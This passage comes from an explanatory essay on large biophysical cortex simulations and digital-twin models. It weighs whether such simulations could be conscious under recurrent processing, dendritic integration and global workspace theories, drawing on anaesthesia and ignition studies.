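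A detailed model that behaves like an animal's cortex does not show that the details were necessary. To test whether they were, researchers have to remove them and see what changes. Blue Brain did this for the wiring by comparing the original connections with simplified ones, but it did not systematically replace the branching cells of the somatosensory model with simpler ones.

The *eLife* reviewers raised a similar question about size. One noted that Isbister and colleagues had devoted only one figure to simulations of the full somatosensory model, and called the advance over 2015 "relatively incremental". The reviewer also wanted to see the model simulate an animal's task or a realistic act of perception. The team answered that a large model is worth studying only once its columns behave correctly. It said its main aim was to give others a well-tested model, and left perception and task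 performance for later work. After the revision, the reviewer thought the team had acknowledged the paper's limitations much better but that most of them remained.

That reply justifies the order of the work but does not answer the scientific objection, because a model can reproduce average responses to a whisker flick without containing whatever lets a rat recognise an object by touch. Another reviewer proposed testing whether the model could reproduce a more demanding result. In awake mice, inhibitory cells in layer 4 filter out signals caused by the whisker's own movement and let touch signals through. The team deferred this test to a future model of the mouse's whisker area.

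### Many parameters, few measurements

Different circuits can produce the same activity. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, although their channels and synapses differed widely. A cortical model has far more parameters, so some of them could be wrong even if its activity matches recordings.

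Blue Brain leaves its model cells and synapses unchanged once they match the data on them. Isbister and colleagues argue that a connection with the right effect on a single cell should also make the right contribution in a population. The policy also helps the team locate errors. Because they can't hide the late inhibition in layer 4 by adjusting other synapses, the error suggests that something is missing from the thalamic connections.

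The team made at least one exception. No one had measured the strength of the thalamic synapses onto excitatory cells in layer 5. The team usually averaged the values for similar connections, but here it used the larger of two values because of the firing rates that the stimulus produced. The departure is small, but it affects the responses that the whisker experiments test.

Some of the lower-level checks are also less independent than they look. Simulated and measured responses at 27 kinds of connection correlated at 0.99, but data were scarce, so the team used the same measurements to set the synapses and to check them. Fixing parameters early prevents one kind of overfitting, but it doesn't make up for missing measurements.

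### Models that predict the recordings

Another way to simulate cortex is to train an artificial neural network on recordings of neurons, leaving out most of the biology. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how Andreas Tolias and colleagues did this with recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching action films. Their model, which they call a digital twin, predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to images the mice have never seen. Blue Brain's models can't do this, because their cells do not correspond to particular cells in a particular animal.

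The network has no built-in information about ion channels or dendrites. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, attributes the network's success to a few patterns of activity that large groups of neurons tend to share. These patterns are similar across individuals, so a network can learn them from the combined data of many animals.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that such models predict well but doubt that they explain much. The mouse model's learned parameters contain information about the types, shapes and connections of neurons, but this does not reveal how the circuit works. Serre and Pavlick compare the problem to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets with a false theory of their motion. They also cite a network that learned to predict orbits from simulated data but failed on related physics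 problems, apparently because it had not learned Newton's laws.

In the past, models that predicted a phenomenon more often explained it too. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which predict the shape of a spike and explain it by the movement of sodium and potassium. The Blue Brain models use these equations, but a network can be hard to understand even when its parts are well understood. A reviewer of the learning study complained that its simulations gave limited insight into mechanisms.

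Research funding is now moving towards prediction. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in models trained on brain data, with Meta, Stanford and Neuralink among those involved. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), Stanford plans ten rounds of human brain imaging, starting with people who watch scenes, remember them and describe them aloud. These data include behaviour and verbal reports, which the rodent simulations lack, but the scanners cannot record individual cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) estimates that data collection will take five years and notes doubts about whether the model will be useful or even feasible.

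In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests a practical middle course, arguing that because nobody built these AI models to explain the brain, researchers should treat them like laboratory animals, altering them and observing what happens. This could show which features of a model produce its brain-like activity, but experimenters would still have to check whether the brain uses the same ones.

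### What "high fidelity" can mean

A simulation can match a cortex's recorded activity, its mechanism or its function, but matching one does not guarantee matching another.

The somatosensory model reproduces average recorded responses to simple stimuli fairly well. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex does better, because it predicts the responses of individual neurons. But a system could reproduce a recording perfectly while working nothing like a cortex, as a computer would if it simply played the recording back.

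The detailed models resemble real cortex most closely in mechanism. Their simulated cells fire because channels open and currents flow, and an experimenter can cut one connection and follow the effects. The match is still approximate, because the models use many estimated values, leave out glia, and use artificial input in place of the rest of the brain. The 2025 mouse cortex model matches individual cells less closely because its dendrites are simpler.

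The simulations have reproduced less of the cortex's function than of its other properties. In an animal, the touch cortex helps to identify objects and guide movement. Spaun does something comparable with much simpler cells, whereas the Blue Brain models have only produced responses that an experimenter can decode. The Blue Brain models might contain circuits that could support these abilities, but nobody has connected the models to a task that would show whether they do.

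The ideal cortical simulation would match a real cortex perfectly in mechanism, and with suitable input its activity would be indistinguishable from that of an animal's cortex. It would also match in function if the function of a cortex is to transform incoming signals into outgoing ones. But if the function is to guide an animal through its surroundings, a cortex without a body could not perform it, however accurately its cells were simulated.

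## Feedback inside the cortex and the thalamic control of layer 5 cells

Some theories of consciousness tie it to a particular kind of signalling among cortical cells, which a simulation could contain without a body. They do not require the cortex to guide an animal or perform a task. The least demanding is the recurrent processing theory of the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who thinks that feedback between sensory areas is enough for experience. In 2020 Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed a more demanding one, dendritic integration theory, which concerns events inside single layer 5 pyramidal cells that the thalamus helps control.

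### The forward sweep and the return signal

When a picture appears, signals pass from the primary visual cortex to higher visual areas and on towards the front of the brain in roughly a tenth of a second. Lamme calls this the feedforward sweep. It can extract a shape or a colour and even trigger a movement, but in his view the person does not yet see anything. The higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, and the two keep influencing each other, in an exchange called recurrent processing.

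Lamme divides normal vision into four stages, and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* applies them to brain tissue grown in a dish. In the first stage, a sweep of activity crosses the sensory areas, and in the second it reaches the prefrontal cortex. In the third, feedback begins among the sensory areas, and in the fourth it also involves the frontal areas. Lamme thinks that experience begins at the third stage and that the fourth adds the ability to report it. Theorists who tie consciousness to brain-wide ignition would say it begins later.

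*A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* explains that much of the evidence comes from experiments that interrupt vision. If a second picture follows the first by about 40 milliseconds, people often fail to see the first. The first picture still produces a forward sweep, but the sweep from the second apparently suppresses the feedback. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can have a similar effect if it comes after the sweep has passed. In 1998 Lamme's own group found that anaesthesia removed a late signal that marks objects against their background in the visual cortex of monkeys, but not the early response.

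Most of these experiments compare seen with unseen pictures in awake people. They are good evidence that feedback makes a difference when the rest of the brain is working normally, but much weaker evidence on whether feedback would be enough for consciousness in a cortex with no brainstem or thalamus.

The claim that feedback is necessary is the less controversial half of the theory. According to *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States*, most neural theories of consciousness agree that purely forward processing is unconscious, however complex it is. But *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* used magnetic pulses and found that conscious perception depended on early activity as well as late, which Lamme would not have predicted. Lamme could reply that the early sweep only enables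 the feedback that follows. The paper considers this reply but argues that it is difficult to separate what enables a conscious process from what constitutes it.

A modeller can easily separate the two stages by blocking the feedback fibres and leaving the forward ones intact. But the simulation produces no reports of experience, so the modeller would not learn which stage mattered for experience.

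### A loop between two simulated areas

In *A biophysically-detailed model of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing*, Sirio Bolaños-Puchet and Michael Reimann looked for both stages in a model derived from the somatosensory one. The model has two areas, X and Y, with over 200,000 neurons each. Area X receives touch signals through thalamic fibres. Apart from background noise, Y receives input only from X, and it sends feedback to X. The description released with the model, *A biophysical model of two interacting cortical areas*, estimates that simulating five seconds of activity takes over seven hours on 1,000 processor cores.

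A stimulus produced two waves of firing in X. Thalamic input drove the first and feedback from Y drove the second, so the simulated cortex goes through the sequence that Lamme describes. To find out what information each wave contained, Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann presented four stimuli, each at a different set of places. In the first wave, different groups of cells in X responded to different stimuli. The earliest group in Y distinguished only between pairs of stimuli. The second wave in X was not specific to any stimulus.

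They also delivered a second stimulus just as the feedback arrived. The combined response was close to a simple sum:

$$R(s,f)\approx R(s)+R(f)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the response of area X to the stimulus alone, $R(f)$ is its response to the feedback alone, and $R(s,f)$ is its response to both together. If feedback changed how the area processed the stimulus, the combined response would differ from this sum.

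Feedback in living cortex seems to do more. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, studied the connections between the primary visual cortex of mice and a higher visual area. Forward signals were more closely associated with adding a fixed amount to a cell's response, and feedback with multiplying that response. When feedback was stronger, the experimenters could also better decode what the mouse was seeing from neural activity. In the touch system, Ryan, Sun-Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical circuitry mediating interareal touch signal amplification*, found that damage to either of two connected areas weakened the response to touch in the other.

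Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann attribute the simple sum to the model's wiring. Its feedback fibres contact cells partly at random, and no learning has matched them to the cells that need their signals. A version with learning might do better. Bolaños Puchet's thesis, *Principles of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing* (2025), traces the loop mainly to forward fibres from layer 5 and feedback fibres from layer 4. The prediction about layer 4 is surprising, because anatomists find that most feedback in living cortex starts in other layers.

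The somatosensory model therefore contains the kind of loop that Lamme's theory requires, but no one has shown that the feedback contributes to perception.

### How small a loop is enough?

The 2015 column represents part of a single area, so it cannot have feedback between areas, but it has many loops between its layers that affect its responses. Nolte and colleagues found that most of the cells that responded reliably to thalamic input did so only because the surrounding circuit amplified the signal.

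Whether such loops are enough depends on how one states the theory. Lamme's main examples involve separate visual areas. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives a more general version, in which any system that feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones is conscious. The column would qualify under that version, but so would the retina, the spinal cord, many electronic circuits and a suitably wired network of a handful of artificial neurons.

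In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme acknowledges that many theories, taken literally, attribute experience to very simple things, and he asks whether they need a "missing ingredient" that would set a lower limit. His earlier work suggests two possible ingredients. Feedback helps group features into objects and separate those objects from the background, and it keeps cells active together long enough to change their synapses.

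Requiring either ingredient would change the conclusion about the simulations. The second would exclude the 2015 column, which has no lasting synaptic change, but not the version of the somatosensory model to which Ecker and colleagues added a learning rule. The first is harder to apply, because no one has tested whether feedback in these models groups the parts of a stimulus. The results from areas X and Y make this seem unlikely, since feedback that is the same for every stimulus could hardly do so.

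*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* accepts that there is strong evidence that recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness, but doubts that anyone can test whether it is sufficient. Lamme allows for experiences that people cannot report, and the only sign of such an experience would be the recurrent processing itself. Testing is even harder with a simulated cortex, because it cannot report anything.

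Another question is whether the loop matters or only the firing it produces. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Albert Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine recording the spikes of a person's neurons, cutting the connections between them, and then forcing the neurons to repeat the recorded sequence. Each cell fires exactly as before, but no cell influences another. If consciousness depends only on the firing, the disconnected neurons should still be conscious, which is hard to believe. A defender of Lamme can avoid that conclusion by holding that consciousness requires the cells to influence one another.

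Nolte and colleagues similarly fed each cell in the column a fixed recording of its neighbours' spikes. The cells received realistic input, but this removed the loops between them. If actual influence is necessary, the theory rules out consciousness in that run, even if it allows consciousness in an ordinary run.

### Two inputs to one cell

Many feedback fibres end in layer 1, where they can contact the tops of layer 5 pyramidal cells. Dendritic integration theory starts from this arrangement. The dendrites near the cell body mostly collect forward signals, which reflect what is happening outside the animal, while the top dendrite mostly collects feedback, which reflects context and expectation.

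The top dendrite is so far from the cell body that its input would have little effect if it behaved like a passive cable. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how the cell overcomes the distance:

1. Inputs that arrive together on one thin branch open NMDA receptors and set off a local spike.
2. Several of these spikes on different branches activate calcium channels near the point where the top dendrite divides.
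3. The calcium channels produce a larger and longer spike, which reaches the cell body and makes it fire a rapid burst.

The process works best when the cell body receives input at the same time. A burst therefore tends to indicate that forward signals and feedback arrived together, whereas forward signals alone usually produce single spikes.

Some nuclei of the thalamus mainly relay signals from the senses. Others, called higher-order nuclei, receive much of their input from the cortex and send signals back to wide stretches of it, including layer 1. In the touch system of rodents, the higher-order nucleus is the posteromedial nucleus, or POm. According to the theory, POm helps control whether activity in a layer 5 cell's top dendrite can reach the cell body. When the dendrite and cell body are coupled, bursts from layer 5 travel to the higher-order thalamus, which excites the cortex in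 return. Decoupling them disrupts this loop and much of the feedback within the cortex.

*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) predicts that cortical processing that does not involve layer 5 pyramidal cells is unconscious. The theory is less clear about what the coupling contributes. Closer To Truth's *Dendritic Integration Theory* quotes its proponents as saying that consciousness is "heavily influenced by, or possibly even synonymous with" the integration of the two streams. The coupling may only enable consciousness if integration just influences it, but is part of what consciousness is if the two are synonymous.

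### What anaesthetics do to layer 5 cells

The main evidence for the theory is an experiment on mice that Suzuki and Larkum published in 2020. They wanted to know why anaesthetics suppress feedback in the cortex but leave forward signals largely intact. They built a tiny optical probe that could excite the top dendrites of layer 5 cells with light, without directly exciting the cell bodies. They measured electrical activity at different depths along the dendrites in both awake and anaesthetised mice.

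In awake mice, exciting the top dendrites quickly made the cell bodies fire. Under anaesthesia, the signal faded on its way down and produced few or no spikes. The result was the same for all three treatments (isoflurane, urethane, and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine). Because these drugs act on different molecules, a shared effect on the dendrite is more likely to be related to loss of consciousness than an effect of only one drug.

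The team then produced the same decoupling in awake mice by blocking metabotropic receptors for either of two transmitters, glutamate or acetylcholine. These receptors start chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. Switching off POm with a drug also decoupled the cells. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, also give the thalamus a role in combining signals within these cells.

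Earlier work had shown that dendritic activity can change with an animal's state. In 2009 Masanori Murayama and Larkum blew puffs of air at the hind limbs of rats. The top dendrites responded four times as strongly in quiet, awake rats as in anaesthetised ones, and 14 times as strongly when the rat moved its limb in response.

Other experiments link the dendrites to perception. Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick when they felt a faint movement of a whisker. When the team artificially excited the top dendrites of layer 5 cells, the mice sometimes licked even though the whisker had not moved. They behaved as if they had felt something, but licking does not prove that they did.

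Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that different anaesthetics synchronised layer 5 cells and no other type of cortical cell. Suzuki and Aru report that the cells' top dendrites meanwhile fell out of step with their cell bodies, and that both changes coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness. Similarly, during sleep spindles, which are short runs of brain waves in non-REM sleep, the top dendrites follow the spindles but the cell bodies do not.

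This is good evidence that decoupling accompanies unconsciousness in rodents, but it does not show that decoupling causes unconsciousness, because anaesthetics have many other effects. Even their effects on layer 5 cells vary. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* attributes the action of another common anaesthetic on these cells to a potassium channel.

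A stronger test would be to restore the coupling in an anaesthetised animal, change nothing else and see whether the animal wakes. Experimenters have come closest by stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised monkeys, which only partly restored consciousness. Activating acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex speeds up recovery from anaesthesia. Both interventions affect much more than the coupling, so neither shows how much the coupling itself contributes.

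### What the simulated layer 5 cells can do

The 2015 column lacks the burst firing that the theory depends on, because its builders copied the steady firing of cells from very young rats. The model cells' top dendrites contain calcium channels, but this does not show that the dendrites can use them to trigger a burst.

The somatosensory model has better dendrites, and its builders used recordings from dendrites as well as cell bodies. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* reports two successful tests on large layer 5 pyramidal cells. The first measured how much a spike shrinks as it travels from the cell body into the dendrites, and the second measured how much a synaptic signal shrinks on its way to the cell body. Both tests are relevant to coupling, but neither checked whether the two kinds of input together produce a calcium spike and a burst.

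The artificial input, a conductance injected at the cell body, makes this harder to judge because much of the input it replaces would arrive on the top dendrite. It can bring a cell to its normal firing rate while the top dendrite stays much less active than it would be in an awake animal.

The model also lacks the receptors that control coupling in mice, which are metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine. Its excitatory synapses have AMPA and NMDA receptors, which are both channels. One type of inhibitory cell acts on GABA-B, a metabotropic receptor, but the model represents its effect as a slow conductance and leaves out the chemistry inside the cell. The separate models of acetylcholine described earlier change a cell's current, voltage or transmitter release, so they do not reproduce this control of coupling either. A simulated dendrite may be well or poorly coupled to its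 cell body, but this coupling cannot change as it does when a mouse goes under anaesthesia.

The somatosensory model includes fibres from POm, which the 2015 column lacked. Like the model's other thalamic fibres, they run only towards the cortex, and the team did not activate them in the whisker experiments. The POm connection that matters most to dendritic integration theory is the one to excitatory cells in layer 5. When the team compared the model with laboratory measurements, the POm fibres' effect on these cells seemed too weak relative to their effect on other cells.

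Someone could repeat Suzuki and Larkum's basic experiment in the model by exciting the top dendrites and counting spikes at the cell bodies. Isbister and colleagues recreated five laboratory experiments, but not this one. In the 2025 simulation of mouse cortex, the result is largely predictable because the simpler dendrites cannot produce calcium spikes.

### Joining a thalamus to the cortex

Blue Brain built a separate model of part of the thalamus and announced it in March 2023 (Blue Brain Project, *News and Press Releases*). Elisabetta Iavarone and colleagues modelled a small piece of the mouse's touch thalamus, with over 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. The model combines excitatory cells that relay touch signals with inhibitory cells from the reticular nucleus, a thin shell around the thalamus. The relay cells excite the reticular cells, which in turn inhibit the relay cells.

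The team changed the cells' excitability to imitate waking and sleep. In the waking condition, the circuit passed touch signals on and enhanced some frequencies of stimulation more than others, because thalamic cells tend to fire when inhibition ends. In the sleep condition, the circuit produced spindles that grew and faded as they do in animals. Interactions within the thalamus were enough to explain this rise and fall, and the cells' excitability controlled how often spindles occurred and how fast they were.

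In the thalamic model, as in the cortical models, the modellers choose the settings that distinguish waking from sleep. The thalamic model has artificial fibres in place of the cortex, and the cortical models have artificial input in place of the thalamus, so connecting the two would replace both substitutes. The cortex could then change the thalamic signals it receives, and the joint model might produce the slow up and down states that the 2015 column lacks.

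Iavarone's team modelled a relay nucleus, but dendritic integration theory requires a higher-order nucleus such as POm. A suitable joint model of the cortex and thalamus would need POm cells that receive bursts from layer 5, fibres from the POm cells back to the cortex, and the receptors through which these fibres affect the dendrites. Acetylcholine would still have to come from outside both the cortex and the thalamus.

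Christopher Whyte, James Shine and colleagues have already built this kind of loop on a much smaller scale. In their model, each layer 5 cell has only two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the top dendrite. Activity in the top compartment can switch the cell from single spikes to bursts, and simulated thalamic cells help control the switch. The model reproduces the main results of Takahashi's whisker experiment. With the same parameters, it also reproduces visual rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye perceives the two alternately.

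The model offers a plausible mechanism for why an animal detects one stimulus and misses another. Whyte and colleagues present it as an explanation of awareness and do not claim that the model itself is aware. But if consciousness required only a thalamic loop with coupled layer 5 cells, the case for consciousness would be stronger for this small network than for the somatosensory model, with its 4.2 million detailed neurons. That is a good reason to treat dendritic integration theory as describing what mammals need for consciousness, without assuming that it describes everything required.

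### Verdicts on the four test systems

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), who are proponents of the theory, mainly discussed large language models and hesitated to ascribe experience to them. Such models have no thalamus, no arousal system and no cells with two compartments. The detailed cortical simulations also lack a thalamus and an arousal system, but they have something like two-compartment cells.

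Aru and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether interactions between neurons are enough for consciousness or whether processes inside each neuron matter too. They do not claim that only mammalian brains or living things can be conscious. A detailed simulation includes some of the processes inside neurons, such as the opening of ion channels, but not the metabolism that keeps a cell alive. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that such a simulation would be conscious, but it does not settle the question.

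Aru has since moved towards a stricter position, biological computationalism, which he defends with Borjan Milinkovic. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises it as the view that the physical and energetic properties of living tissue are part of the computations that support consciousness. Under this view, adding the missing receptors to a program would not be enough to make it conscious. A conscious machine might need a new kind of hardware, according to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*. Dendritic integration theory does not depend on biological computationalism, so the verdicts below assume that simulated cells and loops can count as cells and loops.

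| Test system | Recurrent processing theory | Dendritic integration theory |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | Undetermined: it has loops between layers but no second area | Ruled out: no thalamic loop and no bursting in layer 5 |
| The somatosensory model | Counts if any feedback between sensory areas is enough; otherwise undetermined | Ruled out: no thalamic loop and no receptors to control coupling |
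| The 2025 mouse cortex | Undetermined: no published test of feedback between its areas | Ruled out: no thalamic loop and no calcium spikes in the dendrites |
| The ideal cortical simulation | Counts, given suitable input | Ruled out if the thalamic loop is constitutive; otherwise undetermined |

The somatosensory model meets the condition for consciousness in Lamme's theory when the theory is taken literally. This seems a better reason to think the condition is too easy to meet than to think the model feels the simulated touch. The ideal cortical simulation has a stronger claim to consciousness, because its feedback would shape perception in whatever way feedback does in a living cortex.

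Dendritic integration theory has less certain implications for the ideal simulation than for the other three. The simulation's layer 5 cells would have every receptor and channel, and the modellers could supply the right chemicals and replay recorded spikes through the fibres from POm. The dendrites would then be coupled and the cells would burst as they do in an awake animal, but there would be no thalamus to receive the bursts. In its strict form, the theory holds that cortical activity is unconscious unless it spreads to the higher-order thalamus and back, which would mean the simulation is not conscious. Suzuki and Aru also consider a weaker possibility, that the thalamus and brainstem matter mainly for their effects on cortical cells. In that case an artificial source might produce the same effects, and the simulation could still be conscious.

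## Global workspace and higher-order theories

Lamme thinks that experience begins when sensory areas start to exchange feedback. In the global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, it begins later, when information from one part of the cortex becomes available to many others at once. Sharing information this widely takes more cortex than a column or a touch area contains. In higher-order theories, sensory activity is also not enough, because a perception is conscious only if the system represents itself as having it.

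### Competition, ignition and broadcast

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind consists of many unconscious specialists that work in parallel and exchange information through a single workspace of limited capacity. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, describe how a brain might do this. Most of the cortex, along with the regions beneath it, acts as specialised processors with short or medium-range connections. Workspace neurons have long axons that link distant areas in both directions. They are most common in association areas, such as the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and parts of the parietal cortex further back.

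The processors compete for access to the workspace. If a signal is strong enough and lasts long enough, it reaches the workspace neurons, which send excitation back to the areas it came from. The signal grows and excites the workspace neurons further, while inhibition suppresses competing signals. The result is ignition, a sudden jump to widespread activity that outlasts the stimulus. Other processors can then use the information for speech, planning or memory. According to the theory, being conscious of something means that it has become available in this way.

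The "attentional blink", a well-known lapse of attention, fits this account. People who watch a rapid series of pictures for two targets often miss the second if it comes within about 400 milliseconds of the first. Dehaene (2026) points out that this happens even if they do nothing with the first target, but only if they see it consciously. According to the theory, they miss the second target because the first still occupies the workspace.

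### The theory's own simulations

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003) reproduced the attentional blink in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception*. Their model also predicted that a stimulus becomes conscious all at once rather than gradually, which they confirmed in human volunteers.

Two years later, Dehaene and Changeux used a similar network to study spontaneous activity. Their network has only 960 point neurons, far fewer than the detailed models. It has four levels, from a sensory area to high association areas, and each level has two columns that represent two competing stimuli. Each column has 120 neurons, 30 in a thalamic part and the rest in three cortical layers.

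An isolated column fired only while its stimulus lasted. In the full network, a very brief stimulus sent a single wave of activity up through the levels. A slightly longer one set off a second wave, because the higher areas sent excitation back down before the lower ones had gone quiet. All four levels then fired together for 200 to 300 milliseconds, until the pyramidal cells adapted and became harder to excite. When the team disabled the feedback connections, only the first wave remained. In 100 trials with the same near-threshold stimulus, the second wave was usually either strong or absent.

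A single current, injected into every neuron, represents the combined effect of acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin. It determines how easily the network ignites:

| Arousal current (microamperes per square centimetre) | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | Ignites spontaneously, in a steady succession of states |
| 1.0 | Ignites after a stimulus of 5 milliseconds |
| 0.8 | Ignites after 15 milliseconds |
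| 0.6 | Ignites only after more than 30 milliseconds, and is otherwise quiet |
| Lower still | Never ignites, even after a strong, long stimulus |

Spontaneous ignition started in the highest areas and spread downwards. While it lasted, an outside stimulus produced only the first wave. Dehaene and Changeux suggest this is why people absorbed in thought can fail to notice something in plain view.

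### Ignition in a model of the macaque cortex

The 2005 network has an invented wiring diagram. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene, 2025) uses measured connections between 40 areas of the macaque cortex. The model represents each area as two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, without individual cells.

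The team simulated a task in which a monkey reports a faint stimulus. They injected a small current into the primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds and counted a trial as a "hit" if one prefrontal area was still firing at more than 15 spikes per second late in the trial. When the stimulus was near the threshold, random noise determined whether the trial was a hit or a miss. The visual cortex responded almost identically in both cases. After about 200 milliseconds, a network of frontal and parietal areas either reached about 40 spikes per second or fell back to a low rate. Recordings from monkeys show a similar pattern.

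To explain the jump, the team analysed a simplified circuit with a single area. Its activity depends on the fraction $S$ of NMDA channels that are open:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{S}{\tau}+\gamma(1-S)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate of the excitatory cells, $\tau$ is the time constant with which the channels close, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The cells excite one another, so $r$ rises with $S$. As a result, the circuit can rest at a low value of $S$, near 0, or a high one, near 0.5. There is a tipping point between them, at about 0.2. If $S$ has reached 0.25 when the stimulus ends, it will continue to rise to 0.5. If noise has slowed the rise and $S$ has reached only 0.15, it will fall back to 0.

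The full model ignited realistically only with the right mixture of receptors. Fast AMPA receptors had to carry most of the forward signal for it to reach the frontal areas in time. Slow NMDA receptors had to contribute more to feedback and to the connections within each area. When NMDA receptors supplied only 20% of local excitation, the ignited areas fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second, compared with 40 when they supplied 80%. When they supplied all of it, activity no longer sustained itself.

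The model therefore required the share of NMDA receptors, relative to AMPA receptors, to fall from sensory to association areas. This prediction was surprising because research on working memory had suggested that NMDA receptors matter more in association areas. Existing measurements of receptor density in 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed this decline. The team had tuned the model to make one prefrontal area capable of ignition, but about 17 areas turned out to be capable of it, and the measured connections determined which ones.

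These results support the model as an account of how ignition happens, but they are weaker evidence that ignition is consciousness. Klatzmann and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism could correctly explain the activity even if the workspace theory is wrong.

### Whether the workspace needs a thalamus and arousal

Every column in the 2005 network includes a piece of thalamus. Signals circulate between it and the cortical layers in about 25 milliseconds, which gives the network a rhythm of around 40 cycles per second. Dehaene and Changeux say that this rhythm has no computational role in the model. They didn't test the network without its thalamus, but the macaque model has no thalamus and still ignites, so long-range connections within the cortex are enough for ignition in these models.

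Arousal is harder to do without. Klatzmann and colleagues added a weak "vigilance" current to the upper three-quarters of the areas in their model, and the ignited activity lasted only while this current continued. But the current carries no information about the stimulus, doesn't respond to the cortex, and could come from any source, so it behaves like an enabling condition. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) also lists neuromodulators among the factors that enable consciousness, as opposed to the mechanisms behind a particular experience.

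Most of global workspace theory concerns access to particular contents, so it is more natural to interpret the thalamus and arousal as enabling conditions. The models can't prove this, because their builders reduced arousal to a current from the start. Dehaene and Changeux also propose that spontaneous rhythms in the thalamus and cortex are the neural basis of vigilance, which they call a state of consciousness. On that reading, the thalamus would be part of being awake, even if it is not part of being conscious of a particular picture.

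### What a simulated cortex would have to show

The isolated column in the 2005 network could not sustain its activity, but Dehaene and Changeux note that this depended on their parameters. The simplified macaque circuit, which is also a single area, does sustain activity. A small piece of cortex might therefore keep firing after a stimulus, but it cannot broadcast information because it contains no other processors to receive it. The 2015 column cannot broadcast for this reason. The somatosensory model cannot either, because a signal that spreads through all its areas still reaches only processors of touch.

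A sudden spread of activity isn't enough for ignition either. An ignited workspace represents one content and suppresses the others. The 2015 column's all-or-nothing bursts at high calcium could look like ignition on a graph of average firing, but the bursting column doesn't distinguish one stimulus from another. Klatzmann and colleagues likewise rejected settings under which the entire cortex in their model stayed active.

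A simulation of the whole cortex would make a good case for having a workspace if it passed these tests:

- As a stimulus gets stronger, activity in association areas jumps at a threshold, although activity in the sensory area rises smoothly.
- Near the threshold, identical stimuli produce either a large late response or almost none.
- Areas that serve other functions receive information about which stimulus appeared.
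- A second stimulus soon after the first fails to ignite the network.
- Cutting the long-range feedback abolishes the late response but leaves the early one.

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation includes the areas needed to attempt these tests. The Allen Institute's published visualisation shows the model at rest, without a stimulus, so it provides no evidence on them. A resting run could still be informative, because the 2005 network sometimes ignited spontaneously. Researchers could search the mouse simulation for brief episodes that start in association areas, spread to sensory areas and silence competing groups of cells.

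The model's simple dendrites are less of a problem for global workspace theory than for dendritic integration theory. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, ignition in workspace simulations appears as a rise in voltage in the top dendrites of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. The voltage in a passive dendrite can rise this way without calcium spikes. The balance between fast and slow receptors probably matters more.

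### The Cogitate study and the frontal cortex

In the largest test of the theory so far, the Cogitate consortium compared it with integrated information theory, which locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and independent teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners and, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

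The prefrontal cortex held some information about what people saw. A computer could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time using electrode recordings from there, compared with over 95% using recordings from the back of the cortex. But the prefrontal recordings did not show which way a face was turned, although people can easily see this. Supporters of the workspace theory had also predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis.

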